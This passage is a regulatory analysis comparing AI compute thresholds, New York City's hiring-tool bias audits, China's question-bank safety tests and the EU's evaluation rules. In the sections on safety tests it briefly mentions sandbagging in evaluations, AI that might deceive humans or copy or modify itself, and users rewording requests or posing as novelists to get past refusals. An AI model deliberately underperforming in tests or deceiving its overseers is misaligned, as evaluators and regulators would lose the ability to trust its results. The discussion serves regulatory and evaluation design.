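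The state definitions may also treat two small models differently because of how their developers began. Removing layers from a large model and training what remains on the large model's output looks like a material modification of "a preceding foundation model", so the count would start at 2 × 10²⁶. The count would start at zero for a developer who began with fresh parameters and produced a model of much the same ability. A regulator interested in catastrophic risk seems to have little reason to want that distinction, and the legislators may not have intended it.

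### A heavily fine-tuned model

Suppose a model's original training run used 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer improves it with reinforcement learning. The model generates attempts at a large set of tasks, which takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then trains it on the best quarter of those attempts, which takes another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In the three states, this total puts the model above the threshold if "computing for" reinforcement learning includes generating the attempts. It probably should, since the model needs those attempts to learn. But the definition also refers to a model "trained using" a certain quantity of computing power, and a developer might argue that only the updates to the parameters are training. On that reading, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ and the model is not a frontier model.

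The Korean draft allows a third total. The developer discarded three quarters of the attempts, and might claim that the 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP spent on them did not contribute substantially to performance. Excluding that compute leaves 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The EU guidelines would count the discarded attempts. BSA's complaint that the Korean draft does not define a substantial contribution seems fair.

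The totals become harder to assign when a second company does the reinforcement learning, which used 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, that company becomes the provider of the modified model because it used more than a third of the original model's cumulative compute. The Illinois Act sets no such fraction. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the definition's specifications. Those specifications include the original run, so the second company would seem to qualify, although its own work used only about a third of the threshold.

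Earlier drafts show that legislators knew of the problem. An amendment to SB 315, published by the Illinois General Assembly, expressly covered an unaffiliated person who created a modified version of a model, if that person met the requirements for that version. The enacted definition has no equivalent provision. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, it covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, only one for the combined total.

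In South Korea, the draft notice would give the second company all the duties of Article 32 if its substantial modification brought the system within the law. BSA objects that this company cannot inspect the original training data or the decisions made during the first run, while the original developer has no duties because its model was below the threshold. BSA represents companies that would bear these duties, so it has an interest in narrowing them, but the practical difficulty is real. The second company may not know how much compute the original model used, and without that figure it cannot calculate the total.

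### Counting operations and weighting chips

American export controls use a different measure of computing, one that readers can easily confuse with training compute. Total processing performance, or TPP, describes how fast a chip can work. It helps to determine whether an exporter needs a licence under entry 3A090 of the US control list, which the United States rewrote in October 2023 in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The technical notes to that entry give the formula:

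TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so it counts as two operations in the formula. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If the two inputs have different bit lengths, the exporter uses the larger. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

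The H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its 8-bit peak of about 1,978 trillion gives the same TPP, 1,978 × 8 = 15,824, because the speed doubles while the bit length halves.

The EU's training count gives every operation the same weight, whatever its precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can change the total. For a hypothetical model trained for 28 days on 10,000 H100s, the switch raises the count from 9.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips' status under export rules would not change.

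Each convention suits its own purpose fairly well. An export official wants one figure for a chip that customers may run in any format. If the export weighting were applied to training, a model trained in 8-bit would have half the total of one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations, although the two would probably be about equally capable.

TPP also does not account for how long a chip runs. The export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026, require licence applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in each export item. Ten thousand H100s have a total TPP of about 158 million, whether the buyer trains a model on them or never uses them.

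A smaller difference is that the state definitions count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the EU guidelines and the Korean decree refer only to floating-point operations. If a developer trained a model entirely in 8-bit integers, California's definition would count those operations, but the EU and Korean texts, read literally, would not. Developers rarely train large models this way at present, so the difference is mostly theoretical.

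### The case for a common accounting standard

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in an undated article that compute needs the equivalent of financial accounting rules. Companies don't invent their own bookkeeping, and a firm with accounts at several banks can combine them in one system. CSET found no generally accepted standard for compute, and sometimes even the divisions of a single company don't share one. Many large companies already log their compute use in detail, and cloud providers give customers tools for tracking it, but the records follow different conventions. CSET wants standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to start from these companies' existing internal practices.

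Compute accounting mostly resembles one part of financial accounting, which is dividing shared costs among products. Two accountants usually agree on how much a company paid for electricity but may disagree about how to divide the bill. Similarly, the developer of the distilled model above could know every number exactly and still not know whether its total was 3 × 10²⁴ or 2.1 × 10²⁶, because the total depends on which compute is counted. A standard that only improved the logs would not settle that.

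A common counting rule would have to settle which work belongs to a model in a way that companies could not easily exploit. The obvious ways around a threshold are to move computation into a dataset, an earlier model or another company. Counting everything in a model's ancestry would prevent all three, but it would also treat every descendant of a large model as large. A tiny model trained only to sort emails, using the output of a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP system, would have that system's entire compute added to its own. The EU's treatment of synthetic data falls between this approach and counting only the small model's own training.

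Rules that are hard to exploit can also discourage safety work. The state definitions count any subsequent fine-tuning, which on its face includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations who used another 2 × 10²⁴ on this training would reach 1.01 × 10²⁶, crossing the 10²⁶ threshold and taking on new legal duties by making the model safer. An exemption for safety training would remove that disincentive, but the same fine-tuning often makes a model both more helpful and more cautious, and developers near the threshold would have a strong reason to call it safety training. This makes such an exemption harder to defend than the Commission's exemption for evaluations.

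A standard could be useful without resolving all of these differences if it required developers to report the compute for each kind of work separately and let each law determine which entries to add. For the fine-tuned model, the entries would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ for the original run, 0.5 × 10²⁵ for generating the attempts that the developer kept, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for generating those it discarded, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for training on the kept attempts. Readers could then calculate all three totals given earlier and see which entries make them differ. This seems more achievable than persuading four legislatures and the European Commission to adopt one definition.

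The Illinois Act requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their risk frameworks. This requirement does not help a company count its compute, because it applies only after the company has decided that its model is above 10²⁶.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Better accounting would not answer the objection that training compute is the wrong thing to count. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the Korean threshold blunt and argues for oversight based on performance. The distilled model illustrates the complaint, because much of its ability came from a system whose training most laws do not count. As developers find ways to reach a given ability with less compute, more models of that kind will fall below a fixed threshold.

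In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepted that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may then require further legislation. In South Korea, the ministry launched a study group in March 2026, which BSA expects to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

The main reply is that a developer can estimate training compute from its plans before the model exists, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it has been built. CSET adds that larger systems can show abilities absent from smaller ones, which is a reason to require extra testing of large models before anyone knows what they can do. On this view, the threshold determines who has to test and should not be read as a measure of danger.

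That defence is good for harmless models above the threshold, because testing can clear them later, but much weaker for dangerous models below it, which the law does not require to be tested. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of models above the threshold, whatever its compute. The state definitions contain no such exception, so the distilled model at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would remain outside SB 53 however well it performed.

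## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes a bias test for hiring tools, including the fraction that the auditor must calculate, whereas a compute threshold mostly determines who has to test a model. The city council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), this made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

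### Which tools and which groups

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". According to the statute, as quoted by CIO Dive, these tools use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that helps to make or replaces a discretionary decision. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed this definition in its rule. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore seems not to need an audit, but it would need one if it raised the score's weight to 51%.

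The audit compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The categories come from a federal reporting form with two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, which makes 14 combined groups. The rule does not require comparisons by age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the public comments on the drafts, in which Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had shaped both the definition of a tool and these omissions.

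### From applicant records to a published ratio

The auditor starts with historical data, the records of the tool's real use, and may use test data only when there are too few of these records. An employer may rely on other companies' records only if it has also given the auditor its own, or has never used the tool. In the Department's examples, an employment agency with six months of records may use test data, but an employer with three years of records may not. The rule sets no minimum number of applicants and no requirement for how recent or local the records must be. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) suspect that the applicants in some published audits were not from New York, based on the population figures. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells bias audits, and would restrict the data to the last 12 months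 and to hiring relevant to the city.

The calculation depends on what the tool produces.

| | Tool that selects or classifies applicants | Tool that scores applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for each group | Selection rate: applicants selected ÷ all applicants in the group | Scoring rate: applicants above the median score of the whole sample ÷ all applicants in the group |
| Impact ratio | The group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | The group's scoring rate ÷ the highest group's scoring rate |
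| The Department's example | Men 48%, women 47%; women's ratio 0.98 | Men 54.3%, women 44.7%; women's ratio 0.82 |

The employer then publishes a summary on the employment section of its website. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the date the employer began using the tool. It must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice explains how to request an alternative process, but the rule does not require the employer to provide one.

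### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, though it may be liable for discrimination under other laws. The federal ban on employment discrimination still applies to automated decisions (Legal 500, *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI*, 2026), even though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed its guidance on the subject in 2025.

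Most readers judge the ratio against 0.8, a threshold taken from the four-fifths rule. Under this federal guideline, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the tool just meets the guideline. If it selected 39 women, it would not. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination. The specialists Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe the 80% mark as something Local Law 144 relies on but does not enforce, but the Department's rule contains no such mark.

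An impact ratio above 0.8 can also hide a large relative difference in rejection rates. If a tool rejects 1% of men and 5% of women, women are five times as likely to be rejected, but the impact ratio is 0.96, because the tool selects 95% of women and 99% of men.

### When the median hides the gap

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The employer then interviews the 200 highest-scoring applicants, 150 men and 50 women. The interview rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33.

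This can happen when men's scores are more spread out than women's, so that more men are at the top even though equal shares of men and women score above the median. The median can also mislead in the opposite direction. If 600 men and 400 women scored above it, but the top 200 contained 100 of each, the employer would have to publish an impact ratio of 0.67 for a tool that gave both sexes the same chance of an interview.

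The required figure can even depend on how the vendor designed the software. In the first example, the vendor could have the tool recommend the top 200 applicants for interview instead of giving the employer everyone's score. The same people would be interviewed, but because the tool would now be selecting applicants, the auditor would calculate selection rates and the published ratio would be 0.33.

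Coarse scores can make the impact ratio undefined. If a tool grades applicants from one to five and more than half of them get a five, the median is five and nobody scores above it. Every scoring rate is then zero, so the impact ratio is zero divided by zero.

The Department first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to the median. Filippi and colleagues' *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023) tests both versions on theoretical examples and real recruitment data. It finds cases in which each underestimates bias, because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores, and it proposes two alternative metrics. Holistic AI, which published the paper, sells audits under this law and could benefit from demand for more elaborate ones. But the example of the 200 interviews supports the criticism without relying on the company's data.

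A simpler fix would be to keep the impact ratio but calculate it at the cutoffs employers actually use. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every point in the score distribution, and found at least one published report that already gave results for several cutoffs. Where employers' cutoffs vary, an auditor could report the ratio at, for example, the top 5%, 10% and 25% of applicants, as well as at the median.

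### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor excludes them from the calculation and reports their number. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, which gives selection rates of 50% and 45% and an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants have no recorded sex, and the tool selects 60 of them.

| Who the 200 applicants might be | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
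|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 200 of 400 | 180 of 400 | 0.90 |
| The 60 selected are men, the 140 rejected are women | 260 of 460 | 180 of 540 | 0.59 |
| 30 selected and 70 rejected of each sex | 230 of 500 | 210 of 500 | 0.91 |
| The 60 selected are women, the 140 rejected are men | 200 of 540 | 240 of 460 | 1.41 |

The two extremes are unlikely, but either sex could still be at a serious disadvantage despite the published ratio of 0.90. The employer has to disclose that 200 applicants have no recorded sex, but not that the tool selected 60 of them. With that second number, readers could see that the tool selected 30% of these applicants and 47.5% of the others. The two groups therefore differ in at least one respect that matters, and the auditor has little basis for assuming that including the 200 would leave the ratio unchanged.

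Gerchick and colleagues applied similar reasoning to real audits. For each group, they assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to it, and calculated the lowest and highest selection rates it could then have:

selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

They divided both limits by the published rate of the most selected group. For the women in the example, the limits are 180 ÷ 600 = 30% and 380 ÷ 600 = 63%, so the ratio lies between 0.60 and 1.27. The method is slightly approximate because it holds the men's rate fixed at 50%, but it needs only the figures that employers have to publish.

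The lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios the researchers could examine this way. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That seems the fairer estimate of how often missing data could change a reader's conclusion.

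### Small groups

An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must justify the omission and still give the group's number of applicants and its rate, so readers can work out the ratio themselves. Because auditors don't have to omit these groups, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino overstate the problem when they say that the law "systematically excludes" Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial applicants. But their census figures show that if a pool of applicants mirrored the city's population, the men and women of those three categories would make up six of the 14 combined groups, and all six would fall below 2%. In the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants were often missing for this reason.

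Auditors justify these omissions by saying that the groups are too small for meaningful statistics. But a group's share of the sample is a poor guide to whether it is too small, because the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the group. In a pooled audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, even though that is enough for a precise estimate. In the Department's own example of a scoring tool, which has 168 applicants, a group of four people makes up 2.4% and cannot be omitted.

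In the Department's example of a selection tool, only one of the 14 combined groups has a ratio below four-fifths (0.8). The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. The auditor could have left this ratio out because the group makes up only 0.7% of the sample. However, one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so it is not strong evidence of bias.

Including every small group can make a fair tool look biased. The rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and when there are many small groups, that rate is partly due to chance. Suppose a tool selects every applicant with a probability of 50%, whatever their sex or race, and each of the 14 groups has 25 applicants. The highest selection rate will typically be about 67%. A group with a rate of exactly 50% then gets an impact ratio of 0.75, and several groups would appear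 to fail the four-fifths rule although the tool treats them all alike. A statistician would normally report a confidence interval or a significance test with each ratio, and either would deal with small groups better than the 2% option does.

### What employers have published

Few audits are public. In a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and an employer that decides they don't is not required to post anything. The researchers call this "null compliance".

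Gerchick and colleagues made a larger collection by searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors for about 18 months, because they knew of no public register of audits in the city. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some employers had replaced their 2023 audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the old results.

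The researchers then compared the published ratios with the four-fifths rule and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. None of these low ratios came from comparing men and women alone, so they all involved race or ethnicity. This finding is compatible with Wright and colleagues' sample, where 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so a 4% share of low ratios means slightly more than one per report on average. Small groups easily produce low ratios by chance, so finding at least one ratio below 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool is biased. Finding none is also weak evidence that a tool is fair, since 83% of the audits lacked sex or race data for some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they included.

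The team also found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits. The rule's definition should make this impossible, since no group's rate can exceed the highest rate. The main cause was that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, an auditor who rules out a small group with the highest rate as the comparison may divide by the next highest rate and report the small group at 1.1.

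Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the data source in the other 9%. Some of the test data had no apparent connection to hiring. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. A ratio calculated from random scores should be close to 1 in a large sample, regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

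Historical data can also be uninformative when employers pool it. Suppose several employers' combined records cover 10,000 men and 10,000 women, of whom the tool selected 5,000 and 4,800. The impact ratio is 0.96. One of these employers contributed 100 men and 100 women, and its tool selected 50 of the men but only 20 of the women, a ratio of 0.40. That employer can lawfully publish the 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted. They also found many identical results in reports posted by different employers, including those from JetBlue, Pfizer and others on tools from the vendor HireVue. The pooling rule may explain this, but an applicant to one of these companies would probably assume that the figures described that company's hiring.

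According to Gerchick and colleagues, auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues also said they had difficulty getting the data they needed, and feared that the law was vague enough to let bad actors choose favourable figures. Some published claims go well beyond the evidence. A vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently gave neither the size of each group nor the amount of missing data. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

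### Enforcement

The Department can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but for the first two years it did little to check the audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the findings concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

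The Department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few, but the low number was poor evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the Department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, applicants who don't know that a tool scored them have no reason to call.

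The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised stronger reviews of bias audits with technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look systematically for violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

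The Department has since gained more capacity. In September 2026 its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). That autumn the Department also warned companies against using algorithms in ways that harm workers, and in October it proposed a rule that would stop companies from avoiding liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. The $131.5 million DoorDash settlement that WilmerHale describes concerned delivery workers' pay rather than hiring tools. With more resources, inspectors could catch missing audits and invented data, but they could not object to a properly calculated median ratio, even if it poorly reflected the employer's hiring.

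### The case for the method

The method is cheap because an auditor needs only each applicant's group and the tool's output, not access to the model or a record of who would have done the job well. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that their software can audit a tool for a fraction of the price of a manual audit. This is a seller's claim, but the calculation is simple enough to automate.

A single prescribed statistic also makes audits easier to compare. Gerchick and colleagues could combine audits by 11 auditors in one dataset because all of them had to report the same few quantities, even if they interpreted some of them differently. Critics of the law use evidence from the audits it requires. Despite their objections, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino call the law an important step towards standard independent audits.

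The median has advantages over the average scores in the earlier draft. If men average 60 points and women 50, the ratio of averages is 0.83. A vendor could raise that ratio to 0.94 by adding 100 points to everyone's score, without changing any applicant's rank. The share of each group above the median would stay the same. A fixed cutoff also lets one auditor assess a tool that many employers use with different cutoffs.

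Audits could report more and keep all of these advantages. An auditor who already has the scores can calculate the ratio at several cutoffs in minutes, and needs only a few divisions to find the range of ratios possible given the missing data. The rule permits both additions. The employer paying for the audit may not want them, however, because it gains nothing under Local Law 144 from publishing a second, worse number. Some employers have chosen not to publish any ratio. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that by September 2024 the law had led some to avoid automated tools altogether, although the city was not yet enforcing it.

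Connecticut's new law, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts there may consider an employer's own bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to choose a test that a court would find convincing, whereas New York's fixed formula does not. But the notice doesn't have to contain any results, so applicants may learn which tool assessed them without seeing any figures on how it treats people like them.

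## Safety tests of general-purpose models: fixed pass marks and "state of the art"

New York prescribes a formula for bias audits but no pass mark. China's security standard for generative AI services specifies pass marks, how many test questions a provider needs and how many answers to check. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk to reflect the "state of the art", but it specifies none of these numbers.

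### China's question banks

Providers that register a generative AI service in China submit a safety assessment with their application. Its tests come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned them, with some changes, into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

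The provider prepares three banks of questions, puts random samples of them to the model, and has people or software judge the answers.

| Test | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | At least 2,000 questions on 31 risks | At least 1,000 questions judged by people, and at least 1,000 judged by software | In each sample, at least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
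| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 questions on 17 of those risks | At least 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, gender and health | At least 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The 17 risks in the refusal test are eight violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine kinds of discrimination. The other 14 risks include breaches of copyright and privacy, harm to people's health, and inaccurate answers in services such as medical information.

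The three tests partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. A model that refused every question would produce no unsafe content and would pass the refusal test, but it would fail the test of questions it should answer. Press summaries can conflate the tests. 9to5Mac (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, mentions the 95% refusal rate and the 2,000 questions together, although they belong to different tests.

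The numbers also differ in legal weight. The 2024 document recommended the bank sizes but required the samples and pass marks. The 2025 standard includes only the 90% in its main text and puts the bank sizes, the samples and both refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text is stricter about refusals than the appendix, because it requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. A model that wrongly refuses 4% of harmless questions therefore passes the appendix's test but does not meet the main text's requirement.

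The 2024 document lets a provider carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it does its own assessment, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. In its introduction to the translated 2025 standard, CSET doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

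### What 90% of 1,000 answers shows

Suppose that a model gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 sampled questions and passes exactly. The sample is random, so another sample would probably give a slightly different result. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result, from 88.1% to 91.9%. The test can't show whether the model's true rate (its rate over all questions of the kind in the bank) is just above or just below the pass mark.

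If the true rate is 89%, the model has about a 17% chance of passing. Neither version of the standard limits how many samples a provider may draw before it reports a result, and with five independent samples, the chance that at least one reaches 90% is about 60%. An evaluator who wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 90% would need about 916 acceptable answers instead of 900.

The interval is narrower for someone who only wants to know how the model would do on this particular bank. If the bank has 2,000 questions, the evaluator has already asked half of them, and the interval runs from 88.7% to 91.3%. The refusal test's sample of 300 questions gives a wider interval. A model that refuses 285 of them scores exactly 95%, with an interval from 92.5% to 97.5%.

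These intervals cover only sampling error, not mistakes in judging the answers. The provider writes its own procedure for recognising the 31 risks. If 11% of a model's answers are unsafe and the judges miss one unsafe answer in ten, they will mark 9.9% as unsafe, and the model will pass with 90.1%.

The 90% is also an average over very different risks. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14, which makes 1,130. In a bank of 2,000, the provider may put the remaining 870 on any of the risks, including those its model handles best. If the bank has only the minimum 20 questions on endangering people's physical or mental health, they make up 1% of the total, so a model could answer all of them dangerously and its score would fall by only about one percentage point.

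An evaluator could report a separate result for each risk, but the samples would be small. A risk with 50 questions in the bank would contribute about 25 questions to a sample of 1,000. If 23 of the 25 answers were acceptable, the 95% interval would run from about 75% to 98%.

The provider selects test questions to cover the risks, and most users ask about other things, so the 90% doesn't mean that one answer in ten is unsafe in everyday use.

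### What a question bank cannot detect

A bank of separate questions does not test how a model behaves in a long conversation. After a refusal, a user might reword the request, pretend to be writing a novel, or ask for the information in small pieces. Both versions of the standard allow providers to test conversations of several turns and attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but neither requires these tests.

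A sample this size also cannot reliably detect rare failures. If a model answers all 1,000 questions acceptably, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its failure rate is still about 0.3%, which would allow up to 3,000 unsafe answers in a million similar requests. The test counts each unsafe answer as one failure, although a rude generalisation about a region hardly matters and a single set of working instructions for a weapon could matter a great deal.

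The standard also tests the model's direct output, before any other processing. This is stricter than testing the finished service, because a provider can't pass by adding a filter that blocks bad answers. But it is less informative about what users see, since a service with a good filter may be safer than its score suggests, and one with a clumsy filter may refuse questions the model would have answered.

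A provider can also train the model for the test. The 2025 standard suggests building a "safety risk test question bank", using it to improve the model and then testing the model again. This bank is named separately from the one used for the 90% test, but no rule prevents them from containing the same questions. If they do, the model may pass only because it has learned those answers. The standard recommends monthly updates, which make this harder, but they help little if the new questions closely resemble old ones. According to 9to5Mac, the test has created a market for agencies that coach companies through it.

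The largest omission is a test of what a model is able to do. TC260 told providers in 2024 to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard leaves the passage out. A question about explosives could still come under terrorism or illegal content, but a refusal would not show whether the model could answer if someone removed its safety training.

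### What the EU requires of an evaluation

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act sets the state-of-the-art requirement, which includes adversarial testing such as red-teaming. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. A provider that signs the code must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

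These concern abilities that the Chinese tests leave out, so the methods are broader. The code's examples include question sets, benchmarks, simulations, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and tasks that stand in for classified material. Some testing must be open-ended so that evaluators can discover behaviour they had not thought to look for.

The code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In ordinary research usage, a test has internal validity if the result comes from the model's ability rather than a fault in the test. It has external validity if the result also holds outside the test, and it is reproducible if another team can repeat it and get the same result.

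The code is more specific about elicitation, the effort made in a test to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. For example, a model may fail to find a software vulnerability because the evaluator gave it no tool for running code, or because it had been trained to refuse such requests. The code requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation a relevant attacker could achieve, and to give the model tools and supporting software like those it will have in real use. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Ways to do this include fine-tuning, better instructions and more computing time during the test.

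The people who run the tests need expertise in both AI and the risk in question, shown, for example, by a doctorate, a widely used evaluation method they developed, or three years of relevant work. They must also have enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable example. They need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The engineering budget must be large enough for staff to look for software faults and refusals that artificially lower the score.

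A provider must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or it finds no qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the provider must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### What the EU leaves to the provider

Despite this detail, the code names no benchmark and sets no minimum number of tasks or attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published methods of eight developers with the code's rules on elicitation. It records, among other practices, counting a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success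 is 67% over five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% over ten. An attacker can usually try more than once, so the single-attempt figure would often be misleading, but the code lets the evaluator choose the number of attempts.

The provider also decides what counts as too dangerous. For each of the four risks, it defines levels based on the model's abilities, explains how it will use them, and adds a safety margin. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. China sets the same pass mark for everyone. In the EU, two providers could get identical results and reach different conclusions while both comply with the code. The AI Office can challenge a provider's reasoning, but it has no published number to judge that reasoning against.

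The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the code settles what makes a safety practice "state of the art". The memo, based on a paper of the same title by Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), argues that the term should refer to a process in which the wider community of experts takes part. The large AI companies develop many of the methods for testing dangerous abilities, so they would be setting their own standard if regulators looked only at what those companies do. Involving more experts would help with this problem. But such a process takes time, and some evaluators will have to choose a method before it produces an answer.

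Under the exception for similarly safe models, the provider compares the new model with an earlier one it considers safe. The new model's scores on all relevant lightweight benchmarks must be lower or equal, within a negligible margin of error, although the provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This comparison fails when a benchmark has become too easy, because both models can score 99% even if the newer one is far more capable.

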